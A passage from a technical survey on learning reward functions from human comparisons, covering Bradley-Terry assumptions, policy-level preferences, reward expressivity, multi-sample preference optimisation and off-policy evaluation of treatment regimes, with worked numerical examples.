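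The exact shape of the errors hardly matters here, since a normal distribution in place of the Gumbel also gives 0.77. But the result does rely on the assumption that the error rate depends only on the difference in reward, in the same way for every pair. If the overseer instead always knows which episode is better but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, every pair splits 90 to 10 whatever u is, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model puts "I don't know" exactly halfway, at 0.5.

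Real overseers may depart from the model in more damaging ways. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes two pairs of responses that would both give a choice rate near 100%. The worse response contains an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerously wrong medical advice in the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The paper also found that the model poorly predicted how strong people said their preferences were when asked directly. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the program has to estimate the choice rates from similar pairs.

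*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) turns this worry into a theorem. Let ℓ be the log odds for a pair of responses, v₁ − v₂ the true difference in reward, β the attention that the overseer gives to this pair, and η a default leaning towards one of the two, such as the longer one:

ℓ = β(v₁ − v₂) + η

For any choice of rewards and attention levels, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that put the responses in the right order still fit if attention can vary from pair to pair. In the chatbot example, u = 0.2 fits the 80% and 60% if β is 6.9 for the comparison with a wrong answer and 0.5 for the comparison with a right one. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help.

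Policy comparisons need only the weaker assumption that the overseer picks the better policy more than half the time. The questioner can then ask each question repeatedly and take the majority answer, which changes at p = u. The strength of the preference comes from p, which the questioner sets, rather than from a theory of how people make mistakes. The same majority rule applied to single episodes recovers only their order.

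If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, though, noisy episode comparisons would reveal everything that policy comparisons do, and more. The case for using policy comparisons to measure strength of preference therefore depends on how far real choices depart from that model.

### Everything that policy comparisons can reveal

The 2023 paper left for future work the question of what the full ranking of policies reveals about the reward function. The answer turned out to be useful for checking whether a fitted reward function is close to the true one.

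Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the numbers and none of the rankings, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal and can rank every policy in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, first remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution, then divide by the size of what is left, and only then measure the distance. The result is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically. A small distance also limits the damage from using the wrong one. If r₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

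J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance(r₁, r₂)

where J₁ is value under r₁ and U is a constant that depends on the environment. In 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward function. Two earlier measures, which allow for shaping but not redistribution, both had a correlation of 0.78.

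This method relies on a theorem from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). When every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over successor states. The shaping potential no longer has to be the same at every starting state, because all policies have the same distribution of starting states and so shaping changes all their values by the same amount.

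Their proof counts visits. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and let r̄(s, a) be the average reward for doing so:

J(π) = sum over all s and a of d_π(s, a) × r̄(s, a)

Redistribution leaves every r̄(s, a) unchanged, so it cannot affect any policy's value. Because value is a weighted sum of visit counts, two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if their policy values satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

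With 10 states and 3 actions, r̄ consists of 30 numbers, but some changes to them leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A policy can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there, so the visit counts satisfy one constraint per state. Policies can therefore differ in only 20 independent directions. Changing r̄ along the other 10 directions affects no policy comparison, and these directions correspond exactly to the 10 potentials Φ(s). Multiplying r̄ by a positive constant also preserves the ranking, so unlimited comparisons determine 19 of the 30 degrees of freedom.

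Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy. The reward function therefore has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce, as well as identify the best one. This requires more information about the overseer's goals than identifying the best policy alone.

### Lotteries that no policy can produce

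The table's last row, on lotteries, assumes the overseer can compare any two probability distributions over episodes. This is the setting of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in which preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to scale and zero point. These comparisons reveal everything that error-free episode comparisons and policy comparisons can, because a single episode is a lottery with one certain outcome and a policy is a lottery over the episodes it may produce.

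But the reverse is not true, because real policies produce only some lotteries. No policy in the operation example guarantees that a patient walks unaided. The chatbot example also relied on a convenient supply of policies. Suppose the chatbot is right on 80% of questions and can only answer or decline. If it answers a fraction m of questions, its value is

u + m(0.8 − u)

Comparing every such policy with every other reveals whether u is above or below 0.8 and nothing else.

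The ranking of policies reveals more when the environment is more varied. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the chatbot gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. If u is 0.7, answering an easy question gains 0.2 on average and answering a hard one loses 0.3. The overseer is then indifferent between a policy that declines everything and one that answers every easy question and two-thirds of the hard ones. No other value of u makes those two policies equally good, so the ranking of real policies now determines u exactly.

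Ranking policies within each environment can reveal less about the reward function than ranking all lotteries, however many environments are used. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a counterexample in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In terms of the operation, suppose that walking unaided is worth 1, walking with a stick is worth 0.5, and everything else is worth 0. Then swap the 1 and the 0.5. In any hospital, whatever its success rate, the operation has a positive average reward under both reward functions and nothing else earns anything, so both rank policies by how often they operate. To tell the two apart, an overseer would have to compare operating in one hospital with operating in another that has a different success rate. The overseer could make that comparison from a written description, but not from a batch of episodes from a single hospital.

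### One comparison is one inequality

Since value is a weighted sum, an overseer who prefers π to π′ has stated one linear inequality about the reward function:

sum over all s and a of (d_π(s, a) − d_π′(s, a)) × r̄(s, a) > 0

For Switch and Stay, nearly everything cancels, because they differ only for the half of patients who do not respond to A. The inequality is

0.5 × r̄(no response, B) − 0.5 × r̄(no response, A) > 0

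The two policies differ in only one decision. The average rewards there were 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a difference of 0.1 between the policies' values. Judging the two whole policies therefore assigns credit to that one decision.

Most pairs of policies are harder to interpret. For example, Stay and a policy that gives B in both stages prescribe different drugs from the first day, so their patients reach different states afterwards. The inequality now contains six average rewards, one for each of the two drugs at the start, after a response, and after no response. A preference for the second policy implies only that its weighted sum of these rewards is larger. The overseer would give the same answer whether drug B was better at the start and worse later or the reverse. A comparison of two chatbots that differ in forty habits has the same weakness. The remedy is to compare policies that differ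 in one habit at a time.

An error-free episode comparison is also a linear inequality, but it uses the steps that actually happened instead of the expected visits. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) shows how to fit a reward function to such comparisons by linear programming, a standard method for solving problems with many linear inequalities. The same method would work for policy comparisons if the expected visits were known. An episode's record reflects everything that happened to that patient, including luck that expected visits would average out.

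Even a complete set of inequalities would leave some questions about credit unanswered. Potential shaping can move reward from week 16 to week 8 without affecting any policy comparison, so these comparisons can't determine how much of a recovery belongs to each stage. They do identify an action's advantage, up to one common scale. The advantage is how much better it is to take that action and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping and redistribution both leave advantages unchanged. Policy comparisons can therefore determine whether B is better than A for this patient now, but not how much the first eight weeks contributed.

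Inferring the value of single steps from feedback on whole episodes also takes more data. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that, in the worst case, a learner given one score per episode needs about H times as many episodes as a learner given one score per step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If the learner gets comparisons between episodes instead of scores, the number of episodes that suffices grows with H at the same rate.

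### What fails in a new environment

Suppose the surgeon adopts a better technique, and 80% of patients now walk unaided. If the reward is 10 for walking unaided and 0 otherwise, the operation is now worth 8, which beats physiotherapy at 6. If the reward is 5 either way, the operation is still worth 5, and physiotherapy is better. Both reward functions fit every policy comparison from before the change, so the hospital cannot use those comparisons to choose between the two treatments now.

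A smaller change can still cause a large error. If the new technique raises the success rate only from 50% to 51%, rewards of 4,755 for walking unaided and −4,745 for walking with a stick average 5 under the old technique but 100 under the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if an action's transition probabilities have changed, then for any new average reward, some reward function fits all the old feedback and gives the action that average. The result holds for every source of feedback that redistribution leaves unchanged, including expert demonstrations. In this strong form, it requires rewards that can vary with the state that follows an action.

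The long 2024 study of partial identifiability illustrates the problem with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it goes right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 3 for a straight move to the right and 0 for each diagonal one, and another gives −3 and 3, so both average 1. Both also give the opposite rewards for moves to the left, so trying to go right is best under either function. Once the floor is dry and every move goes straight, going right is best under the first function and going left is best under the second.

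Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the overseer discounts by 0.9 per step, and shaping adds 90 to the reward for the first step of a route and subtracts 100 from the reward for the second. The discounted total of these changes is 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so comparing policies or complete episodes can't reveal the shaping. If someone later uses the same reward function with a discount factor of 0.95, the shaping lowers the route's discounted total by 5. Shaping a thousand times larger would lower it by 5,000.

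Episode comparisons do better when only the transition probabilities change, because they can distinguish the results of an action. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, or if the overseer can compare arbitrary lotteries, the remaining ambiguity does not affect the ranking of policies under any transition probabilities. This holds only for steps that could already occur. For example, comparing episodes from a chatbot that could not run code does not show what it should do when it can.

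All these failures are worst cases, and a program would be unlikely to settle on 4,755 and −4,745. Skalse and Abate note that the guarantees improve if the true reward function is simple and the program looks for a simple one. But looking for simple rewards can also lead to mistakes. A program that looks for the smallest rewards that fit the surgeon's old policy comparisons would choose 5 and 5. If the true rewards are 10 and 0, it would then reject the better operation. Asking the overseer to compare one patient who walks unaided with one who needs a stick would reveal the mistake.

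## Preferences that only a whole policy can satisfy

In the surgeon's case the overseer had a reward function, and the only difficulty was learning it. But no reward function can express some reasonable preferences. A program that fits a reward function to the answers of an overseer with such preferences will get something wrong, however many answers it has. Several of these preferences concern how a policy behaves across many episodes, so no single episode can satisfy or violate them.

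### Tasks that no reward function expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a Markov reward function can express. A reward function is Markov if the reward for each step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The paper considers three forms of task.

| Form of the task | What a reward function must do to express it |
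|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Give every acceptable policy the highest value, and every other policy less |
| An ordering of policies | Give the policies values in that order |
| An ordering of episodes of a fixed length | Give the episodes returns in that order |

A looser version of the first form lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy.

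A reward function can make a single acceptable policy optimal by giving 1 for each action that the policy would take and 0 for any other. When two or more policies are acceptable, a reward function that makes them all optimal may also make unacceptable policies optimal. Suppose a robot on a grid must always go in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. It may start in any square, and it knows only which square it is in. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every square. A policy that goes left in some squares and up in others therefore takes only best actions, so it is also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

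A smaller example can be checked with addition alone. A hospital's software fills in an admission form and a discharge form, and can write dates with the day first or the month first. Either format is fine if both forms use it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for day-first and month-first dates on the admission form, and d₁ and d₂ the same for the discharge form. The two consistent policies are worth a₁ + d₁ and a₂ + d₂, and the two inconsistent ones are worth a₁ + d₂ and a₂ + d₁. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of rewards makes both consistent policies worth more than both inconsistent ones. The rewards therefore can't meet the looser standard either, and ordering episodes instead of policies doesn't help, because the returns are the same four sums. Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this example, in which the agent has to act differently in two states.

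They also give an algorithm that decides whether a reward function exists for a given task in a known, finite environment. The algorithm first computes the expected state visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal value and put them ahead of the others by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward function exists. They ran the algorithm on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

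Some tasks call for randomness, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. The value of a policy is

J = p(rock) × r(rock) + p(paper) × r(paper) + p(scissors) × r(scissors)

If the rewards for the three moves differ, the best policy always plays the move with the highest reward. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that always plays rock and loses to any opponent who notices. No choice of rewards makes the equal mixture of moves the only best policy.

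A quick test is to mix two policies by tossing a coin before each episode to decide which one to follow. If the overseer scores each episode separately, the mixture's value is exactly halfway between the values of the two policies, whatever the scoring rule, so it can't be higher than both. If an overseer prefers the mixture to both policies, then no score for single episodes captures what that overseer wants, whether or not the score is Markov.

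### When no single output is wrong

When someone asks an image model for a picture of a software engineer, either a man or a woman is fine, but an overseer may well object to a model that always draws a man. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from this case. The same problem arises when a language model writes a story about an engineer. By the coin-toss test, no score for single pictures or stories can rank an even mixture above both "always a man" and "always a woman".

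Ordinary preference training does not correct the imbalance, and it can make it worse. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain. If the initial model draws nine men for every woman and both kinds of picture earn the same reward, the trained model also draws nine men for every woman. If men earn 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the ratio rises to about 24 to 1. A developer could get an even split by adding β × log 9, or 0.22, to the reward for each picture of a woman. But that figure comes from the initial model's habits. Nobody comparing two pictures would supply it.

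Lack of variety is the same problem with more categories. Lanchantin and colleagues asked models 10,000 times for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced only about 255 first names and 38 occupations. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model named more than a tenth of its people Astrid, though nothing is wrong with any single use of the name.

A preference for treating users equally can fail the test too. Suppose a chatbot serves English and Welsh speakers, and the overseer judges it by its accuracy for whichever group it serves worse. One policy is right 90% of the time in English and 50% in Welsh, and another has these figures reversed, so both score 50%. Tossing a coin between them for each question gives 70% in both languages, which the overseer prefers to either. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can express an objective combining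 several rewards only if the objective ranks policies by a weighted sum of their values under those rewards. Judging by the worse-served group does not rank policies this way unless the same group always does worse.

A different argument shows that scores for whole episodes cannot express a tolerance for disasters up to a limit. Suppose the overseer accepts up to 2 dangerous answers in every 10,000 and treats all rates below that limit as equally good. Three policies differ only in their rates, which are 0, 1 and 3 per 10,000. If each dangerous answer lowers the score by C, the policies lose 0, C and 3C over 10,000 answers. The overseer is indifferent between the first two, so C must be 0, but then the third scores as well as the others despite exceeding the limit. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023)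 proves more generally that no score for whole episodes can express the goal of reaching a given probability while being indifferent to anything beyond it. A reward function can express a fixed tradeoff between disasters and usefulness, but many safety rules set limits instead.

Risk aversion is a milder case. In Skalse and Abate's example, an overseer prefers a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble returns 5.5 on average. Scoring each episode by the square root of its return would express this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. In general, no Markov reward can reproduce such a score, because the value of one more unit of return depends on how much the episode has already accumulated. But the preference is still about single episodes, so comparisons of episodes can convey it.

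### Training on groups of outputs

If the overseer's preference is about groups of outputs, the obvious remedy is to collect judgements of groups and train on those. Wang and colleagues do this by extending direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the model being trained as its own reward function. The score of a response is

s(y) = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

so a response scores well if training has made it more likely than it was. The loss for each compared pair is the one for fitting a reward function, with s in place of the return: −log σ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

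The multi-sample version, mDPO, starts from two groups of k responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. It scores every response as before, averages the scores within each group, and minimises

−log σ( average s in the chosen group − average s in the rejected group )

Averaging rather than adding keeps group size from affecting the result. A variant called mIPO drops σ and penalises the squared difference between the chosen group's lead and a fixed target.

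Ideally, both averages would cover every response the two sources might produce, but in practice k is only a handful. The estimated loss therefore varies with the responses sampled. It is also biased, because the errors don't cancel when the program squares them. Suppose the chosen group's true lead is exactly on target, so that the true loss is 0, and the scores within each group have a variance of 4. With one response per group, the estimated loss averages 4 + 4 = 8. With five, it averages 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Training would then partly work to shrink the spread of scores, which is not the goal. For mIPO, the bias can be removed exactly by estimating each group's variance, dividing it by k and subtracting the result from the loss, which requires at least two responses per group. For mDPO, the curve of σ rules out such a simple correction, but the bias and variance both shrink as k grows. Larger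 groups need more memory and computation.

There is a further difficulty in the objective itself. Suppose the chosen group has three stories about women and three about men, the rejected group has six about men, and all stories about the same gender have the same score. The chosen group's lead is then

½ s(woman) + ½ s(man) − s(man) = ½ ( s(woman) − s(man) )

The mDPO loss keeps falling as women become more likely relative to men, even past half. The overseer preferred balance, but the score fitted to that preference favours women. Drawing fresh groups from the updated model would help, because if the model had swung too far, it would produce groups made up entirely of women, and these would start losing comparisons. An extra term that rewards the model for making the chosen group itself likely would also help. Wang and colleagues added such a term when they trained models to produce random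 numbers, but they did so because the models otherwise produced numbers outside the requested range.

In that experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups. The chosen groups had evenly spread numbers and the rejected groups did not. On 100 test prompts, mIPO gave a more even spread than its single-response counterpart, IPO, 95% of the time, and mDPO beat DPO 80% of the time. The single-response methods also each beat plain fine-tuning at least 98% of the time. This may be because a training pair that marks 3 as better than 7 can record which group each number came from, even if nobody thinks 3 is the better number.

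The picture experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 occupations, a fifth of which were kept for testing. Each chosen group had six pictures, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the rejected pictures came from the original model. The measure is the chance that two pictures drawn at random, with replacement, from the model's output fall into different categories.

| | Gender | Race |
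|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |
| Perfect balance | 0.500 | 0.667 |

A gender score of 0.353 corresponds to a 77-to-23 split, so the best method was still far from even. Plain fine-tuning on balanced pictures also beat DPO on both measures, which suggests much of the gain came from the pictures rather than from comparing them.

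Results for fiction were more mixed. With groups of five, mIPO cut the KL divergence from an equal mix of genres to 0.050, down from 0.125, while mDPO cut it only to 0.142, down from 0.170. GPT-4o also scored the writing out of 14, giving 11.5 to mDPO with groups of five and 10.6 to DPO. The chosen stories came from a newer model than the rejected ones, so the groups differed in quality as well as variety.

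In one experiment, Wang and colleagues labeled every response from a 70-billion-parameter model as better than every response from an 8-billion-parameter one, which is right on average but wrong for some pairs. With these labels, comparing groups of responses worked better than comparing single responses. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o judged the comparisons instead. Groups can therefore help by averaging out wrong labels, even if the overseer has no preference about groups.

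### Variety without judging groups

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but changes which pairs of responses the model learns from. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. The most unusual response among those scored near the top of the range becomes the chosen one, and the least unusual among those near the bottom becomes the rejected one. "Unusual" can mean that the model was unlikely to write the response, that its words are rare in the pool, or that another language model picked it out. A setting ρ determines how far the two groups extend from the top and bottom of the range, and with ρ at 0% the method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses.

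When asked to describe random people, the original Llama model gave distinct names, cities and occupations 24% of the time on average. DPO with fresh responses at each step reduced this to 9%, and DivPO raised it to 54%. When asked to list five words for a story with a given title, models trained using DivPO with ρ at 30% gave lists that were 75% more diverse than those from DPO, but had a 6% lower quality score.

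When DivPO draws its pool of responses from the current model, a response loses its advantage as it becomes common, so DivPO is less prone to overshoot than mDPO with fixed groups. But DivPO relies on a formula for unusualness instead of an overseer's judgement of whole groups, and a formula based on rare words might not detect that all the engineers are men.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, do compare sets, but their preferences are not about sets. When responses have scores, the program puts those above the average for the prompt in the chosen set and the rest in the rejected set. Five copies of one good answer would all count as chosen. The loss depends on the chosen set's share of a total,

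( sum of exp s(y) over the chosen set ) / ( sum of exp s(y) over both sets )

and a model can make this share large by raising a single chosen response.

*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgements of sets of pictures. Image models turn random noise into a picture, and often produce nearly the same picture from different noise. The method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the noise for four pictures at once to increase a measure of how much they differ. People who compared the resulting sets preferred those made with measures of the whole set to those made with the average difference between pairs of pictures. On one model, the effective number of distinct pictures rose from 2.0 to the maximum of 4.0, with no loss on an automatic measure of quality. The study used people's judgements to choose between measures, but did not train a policy on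 them.

### Is a batch just a long episode?

A batch of 100 pictures can be treated as one long episode whose return is the overseer's judgment of the batch. The problem then looks like ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that it may not need new theory.

Formally, this often works. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the construction. If u(h) is the worth of everything that has happened so far, pay each new step t the amount by which it changes that worth:

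r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the value of the whole batch. But each reward now depends on the complete history, so the system that computes it may have to store all of that history.

How much it must remember depends on what the overseer cares about. If the overseer cares only about gender, a count of the women so far is enough. With six combinations of gender and race, 100 pictures can produce about 97 million different tallies, or 6¹⁰⁰ sequences if the order matters. Both numbers would be larger for free text, which has vastly more than six categories.

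The solution to the enlarged problem may also be impossible to use. A policy with access to the tally can alternate between men and women and balance every batch exactly. But a deployed model answers thousands of people separately, usually with no record of what it drew for the others. Without the tally, the best it can do is choose at random, and ten random pictures split five and five only 25% of the time. The standard theory guarantees an optimal policy that never needs to randomise only if the policy has access to the full state.

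Judging whole batches also makes training harder, because a learner can't tell from one verdict on 100 pictures which of them helped. Ren and Xie's worst-case result implies that a learner with one score per batch may need about 100 times as many batches as a learner with a score for every picture.

This last drawback is sometimes avoidable. Skalse and Abate point out that if the objective is a smooth function of several values, a program can follow its slope. Let w be the share of women and −(w − ½)² the objective. The slope is 1 − 2w, so each picture of a woman gets a reward of 0.8 when the share is 10%, 0 at 50%, and −0.4 at 70%. At any moment this is an ordinary reward for single pictures, which the program recalculates as the policy changes. But this method requires a formula for the objective, which an overseer who can only say which batch is better has not provided.

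For limits on disasters, even the formal argument is only approximate. Suppose a batch of 10,000 answers scores 1 if it contains at most 2 dangerous ones and 0 otherwise. A policy that gives 1 dangerous answer per 10,000, which the overseer finds fully acceptable, passes 92% of the time. A policy that gives 3 per 10,000, which the overseer finds completely unacceptable, still passes 42% of the time. With a million answers per batch and a limit of 200 dangerous ones, the first policy passes almost exactly 100% of the time and the second almost exactly 0%. So a single episode can stand in for the policy here, but it has to span a million conversations.

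The objection is correct that we can usually express these preferences by enlarging the problem, but the larger problem may be impractical to solve. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and suspect that the most expressive ones are impractical to optimise in general.

### Which axiom each preference breaks

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly when preferences do reduce to a reward. They assume that an overseer ranks policies only by the histories these produce, and then state five axioms about lotteries over histories:

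- **Completeness:** the overseer can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** preferring A to B means preferring a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds for a biased coin.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

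The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they guarantee a score for whole histories whose average ranks every lottery. All five hold if and only if the score also breaks down into steps:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The date forms satisfy the first four axioms but break the fifth. A day-first discharge form is better after a day-first admission form and worse after a month-first one. Multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink it but can't reverse it.

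A preference for balance violates the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an overseer who is indifferent between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman must also be indifferent between either picture and a coin toss between them, but an overseer who wants balance prefers the coin toss. Preferences that set a limit also violate independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that they can violate continuity as well. Suppose one policy is useful and sits exactly at the limit, a second is safe but nearly useless, and a third is over the limit. Mixing even a little of the third into the first breaches the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as the second, although continuity requires that one exist.

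| Preference | What it breaks | Is a score for whole episodes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Between policies that differ only in situations that never arise | The assumption that only histories matter | No |
| Same direction, or same date order, within an episode | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Square root of the return | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Rock, paper and scissors equally often | Independence | No |
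| Balance or variety across separate outputs | Independence | No |
| Accuracy for the worse-served group | Independence | No |
| A limit on the rate of disasters | Independence, sometimes continuity | No |
| Policies that beat each other in a circle | Transitivity | No |

Bowling and colleagues discuss an overseer who subtracts a penalty for the variance of the return, and they trace the problem to a violation of the fifth axiom, which a larger state can repair. That works for their example, but a variance penalty can also violate independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, the overseer prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but also prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores only 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

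A preference like that looks like a mistake, and someone who trusts the axioms may say the same of every "No" in the table. For pictures, a good reply is that the whole collection people see is what matters, and preferences between collections can satisfy independence. This treats the collection as one long episode. The reply fails when there is no larger batch to consider. Suppose two equally sick patients need the only available kidney, and the hospital can either toss a coin or always choose the patient whose surname comes first in the alphabet. One patient gets the kidney either way, and neither result is better than the other, but many people would still insist on the coin. The hospital could add the method of choosing to the patient's record, but an overseer who judged the record on that basis would be judging the policy.

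## Estimating a policy's value from episodes that other policies produced

An overseer who judges a policy as a whole needs to know how well the policy does on average. The direct way is to run it many times, but this is slow, and an untested treatment or chatbot may harm people. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's value from episodes that other policies produced. Biostatisticians do this routinely, because old trials and hospital records usually include some patients who happened to get the treatments a new regime would prescribe.

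### Why the obvious average is wrong

Suppose researchers start 200 patients on drug A. Those who respond stay on it. The researchers randomly assign half of the others to switch to drug B and half to take a higher dose of A. Each patient receives a health score at the end. The figures are again invented.

| Group | Patients | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Responded and stayed on A | 80 | 10 |
| Did not respond, switched to B | 60 | 6 |
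| Did not respond, took more A | 60 | 4 |

What is the value of the regime "A, then switch if no response"? The treatments of 140 patients agree with it, and their average score is

(80 × 10 + 60 × 6) / 140 = 8.29

But if every patient followed the regime, 40% would respond and average 10, and the other 60% would switch and average 6, so the regime's value is 7.6.

The plain average is too high because responders make up 57% of the patients who followed the regime but only 40% of all patients. This happened because the second randomisation sent half of the non-responders to the other regime and left every responder in place. A larger trial would have the same problem. The plain average for "A, then more A if no response" is also too high, at 7.43 against a true value of 6.4, and the gap between the two regimes' plain averages is 0.86, while the true gap is 1.2.

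### Standardising and weighting

One way to get 7.6 is to average within each group and then combine the groups in the right proportions, as in the calculation above. Statisticians call this the g-formula:

value = sum over responses of P(response after A) × E[ score | A, response, the regime's next treatment ]

With more stages, the sum runs over every possible history, so the analyst must model how patients react to each treatment as well as their final scores.

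Inverse probability weighting needs neither. Each responder had a 100% chance of staying on the regime and gets a weight of 1. Each non-responder who switched had a 50% chance of doing so and gets a weight of 2, to stand in for a similar patient who was assigned the higher dose. Everyone else gets 0:

(80 × 1 × 10 + 60 × 2 × 6) / 200 = 7.6

For a regime with several stages, the weight is one over the product of the probabilities of the treatments received, and Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, show that only patients who followed the regime at every stage count. If the policy of interest π can randomise and a logging policy b produced the episodes, the weight is

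w = π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁) × …

This is the ratio of the episode's probabilities under the two policies. The terms for the starting state and for how the environment changes after each action are the same in both, so they cancel.

Both methods require positivity, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment the regime might call for. If doctors never switched patients over 80, the records cannot show what switching does at that age. Both methods also assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that all confounders were recorded.

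### Working backwards with Q-learning

The g-formula and weighting evaluate a proposed regime, while Q-learning searches for the best one, starting at the last stage. Suppose the same trial also started 200 patients on drug B. Of these, 120 responded and averaged 8. Of the 80 who didn't respond, 40 switched and averaged 6, and 40 took more B and averaged 5.5.

The raw averages slightly favour starting with B, by 7.1 to 7.0. But the patients who started with A include 60 who then got the worse second treatment. Q-learning predicts the score for each history and second treatment, and picks the treatment with the higher prediction. Here that is to switch, whichever drug came first. It then replaces each patient's score with the prediction under the best second treatment and averages by first treatment:

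- **Start with A:** 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6
- **Start with B:** 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2

So A is the better start. In longer problems, the calculation repeats back to the first stage. Some chronic diseases have no last stage to begin from, and for these Ertefaie (2014), in *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings*, looks for a single function that satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

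where Q(s, a) is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best treatment from then on.

Q-learning needs accurate predictions at every stage, and these are hard to get. Suppose a treatment's benefit is 10 − L, where L is some blood measurement. If doctors treat only the patients it helps, the gain is 10 − L when L is below 10 and zero otherwise, so its graph bends at 10. The model for the previous stage has to predict the average of this gain, and ordinary linear regression does that poorly even if a linear model is correct for the last stage.

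A-learning models only the difference between treatments and the probability of receiving each one, so it doesn't need a correct model of how patients would do without treatment. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account of both methods. In Wang and Tom's simulation of 500 patients, A-learning's cut-offs for treatment were closer to the true ones than Q-learning's. Q-learning recommended second-stage treatment for patients below 312 on a health measure, and A-learning for those below 353. At the first stage, the cut-offs were 204 for Q-learning and 269 for A-learning.

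### Combining predictions with weights

The augmented, or doubly robust, estimator uses a prediction for every patient and then corrects it with the weighted errors of those who followed the regime:

value = average of [ m(x) + w × (y − m(x)) ]

where m(x) is the predicted score under the regime for a patient with history x, y is the actual score, and w is the weight, which is 0 for anyone who did not follow the regime.

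Suppose the model predicts 9 instead of 6 for patients who switch. The predictions alone then give (80 × 10 + 120 × 9) / 200 = 9.4. But the 60 patients who switched scored 3 less than predicted on average, and each has a weight of 2, so the correction is −360 / 200 = −1.8, which brings the estimate back to 7.6. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero even if the weights are wrong.

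| Predicted score after switching | Assumed chance of switching | Predictions only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (right) | 50% (right) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 50% (right) | 9.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
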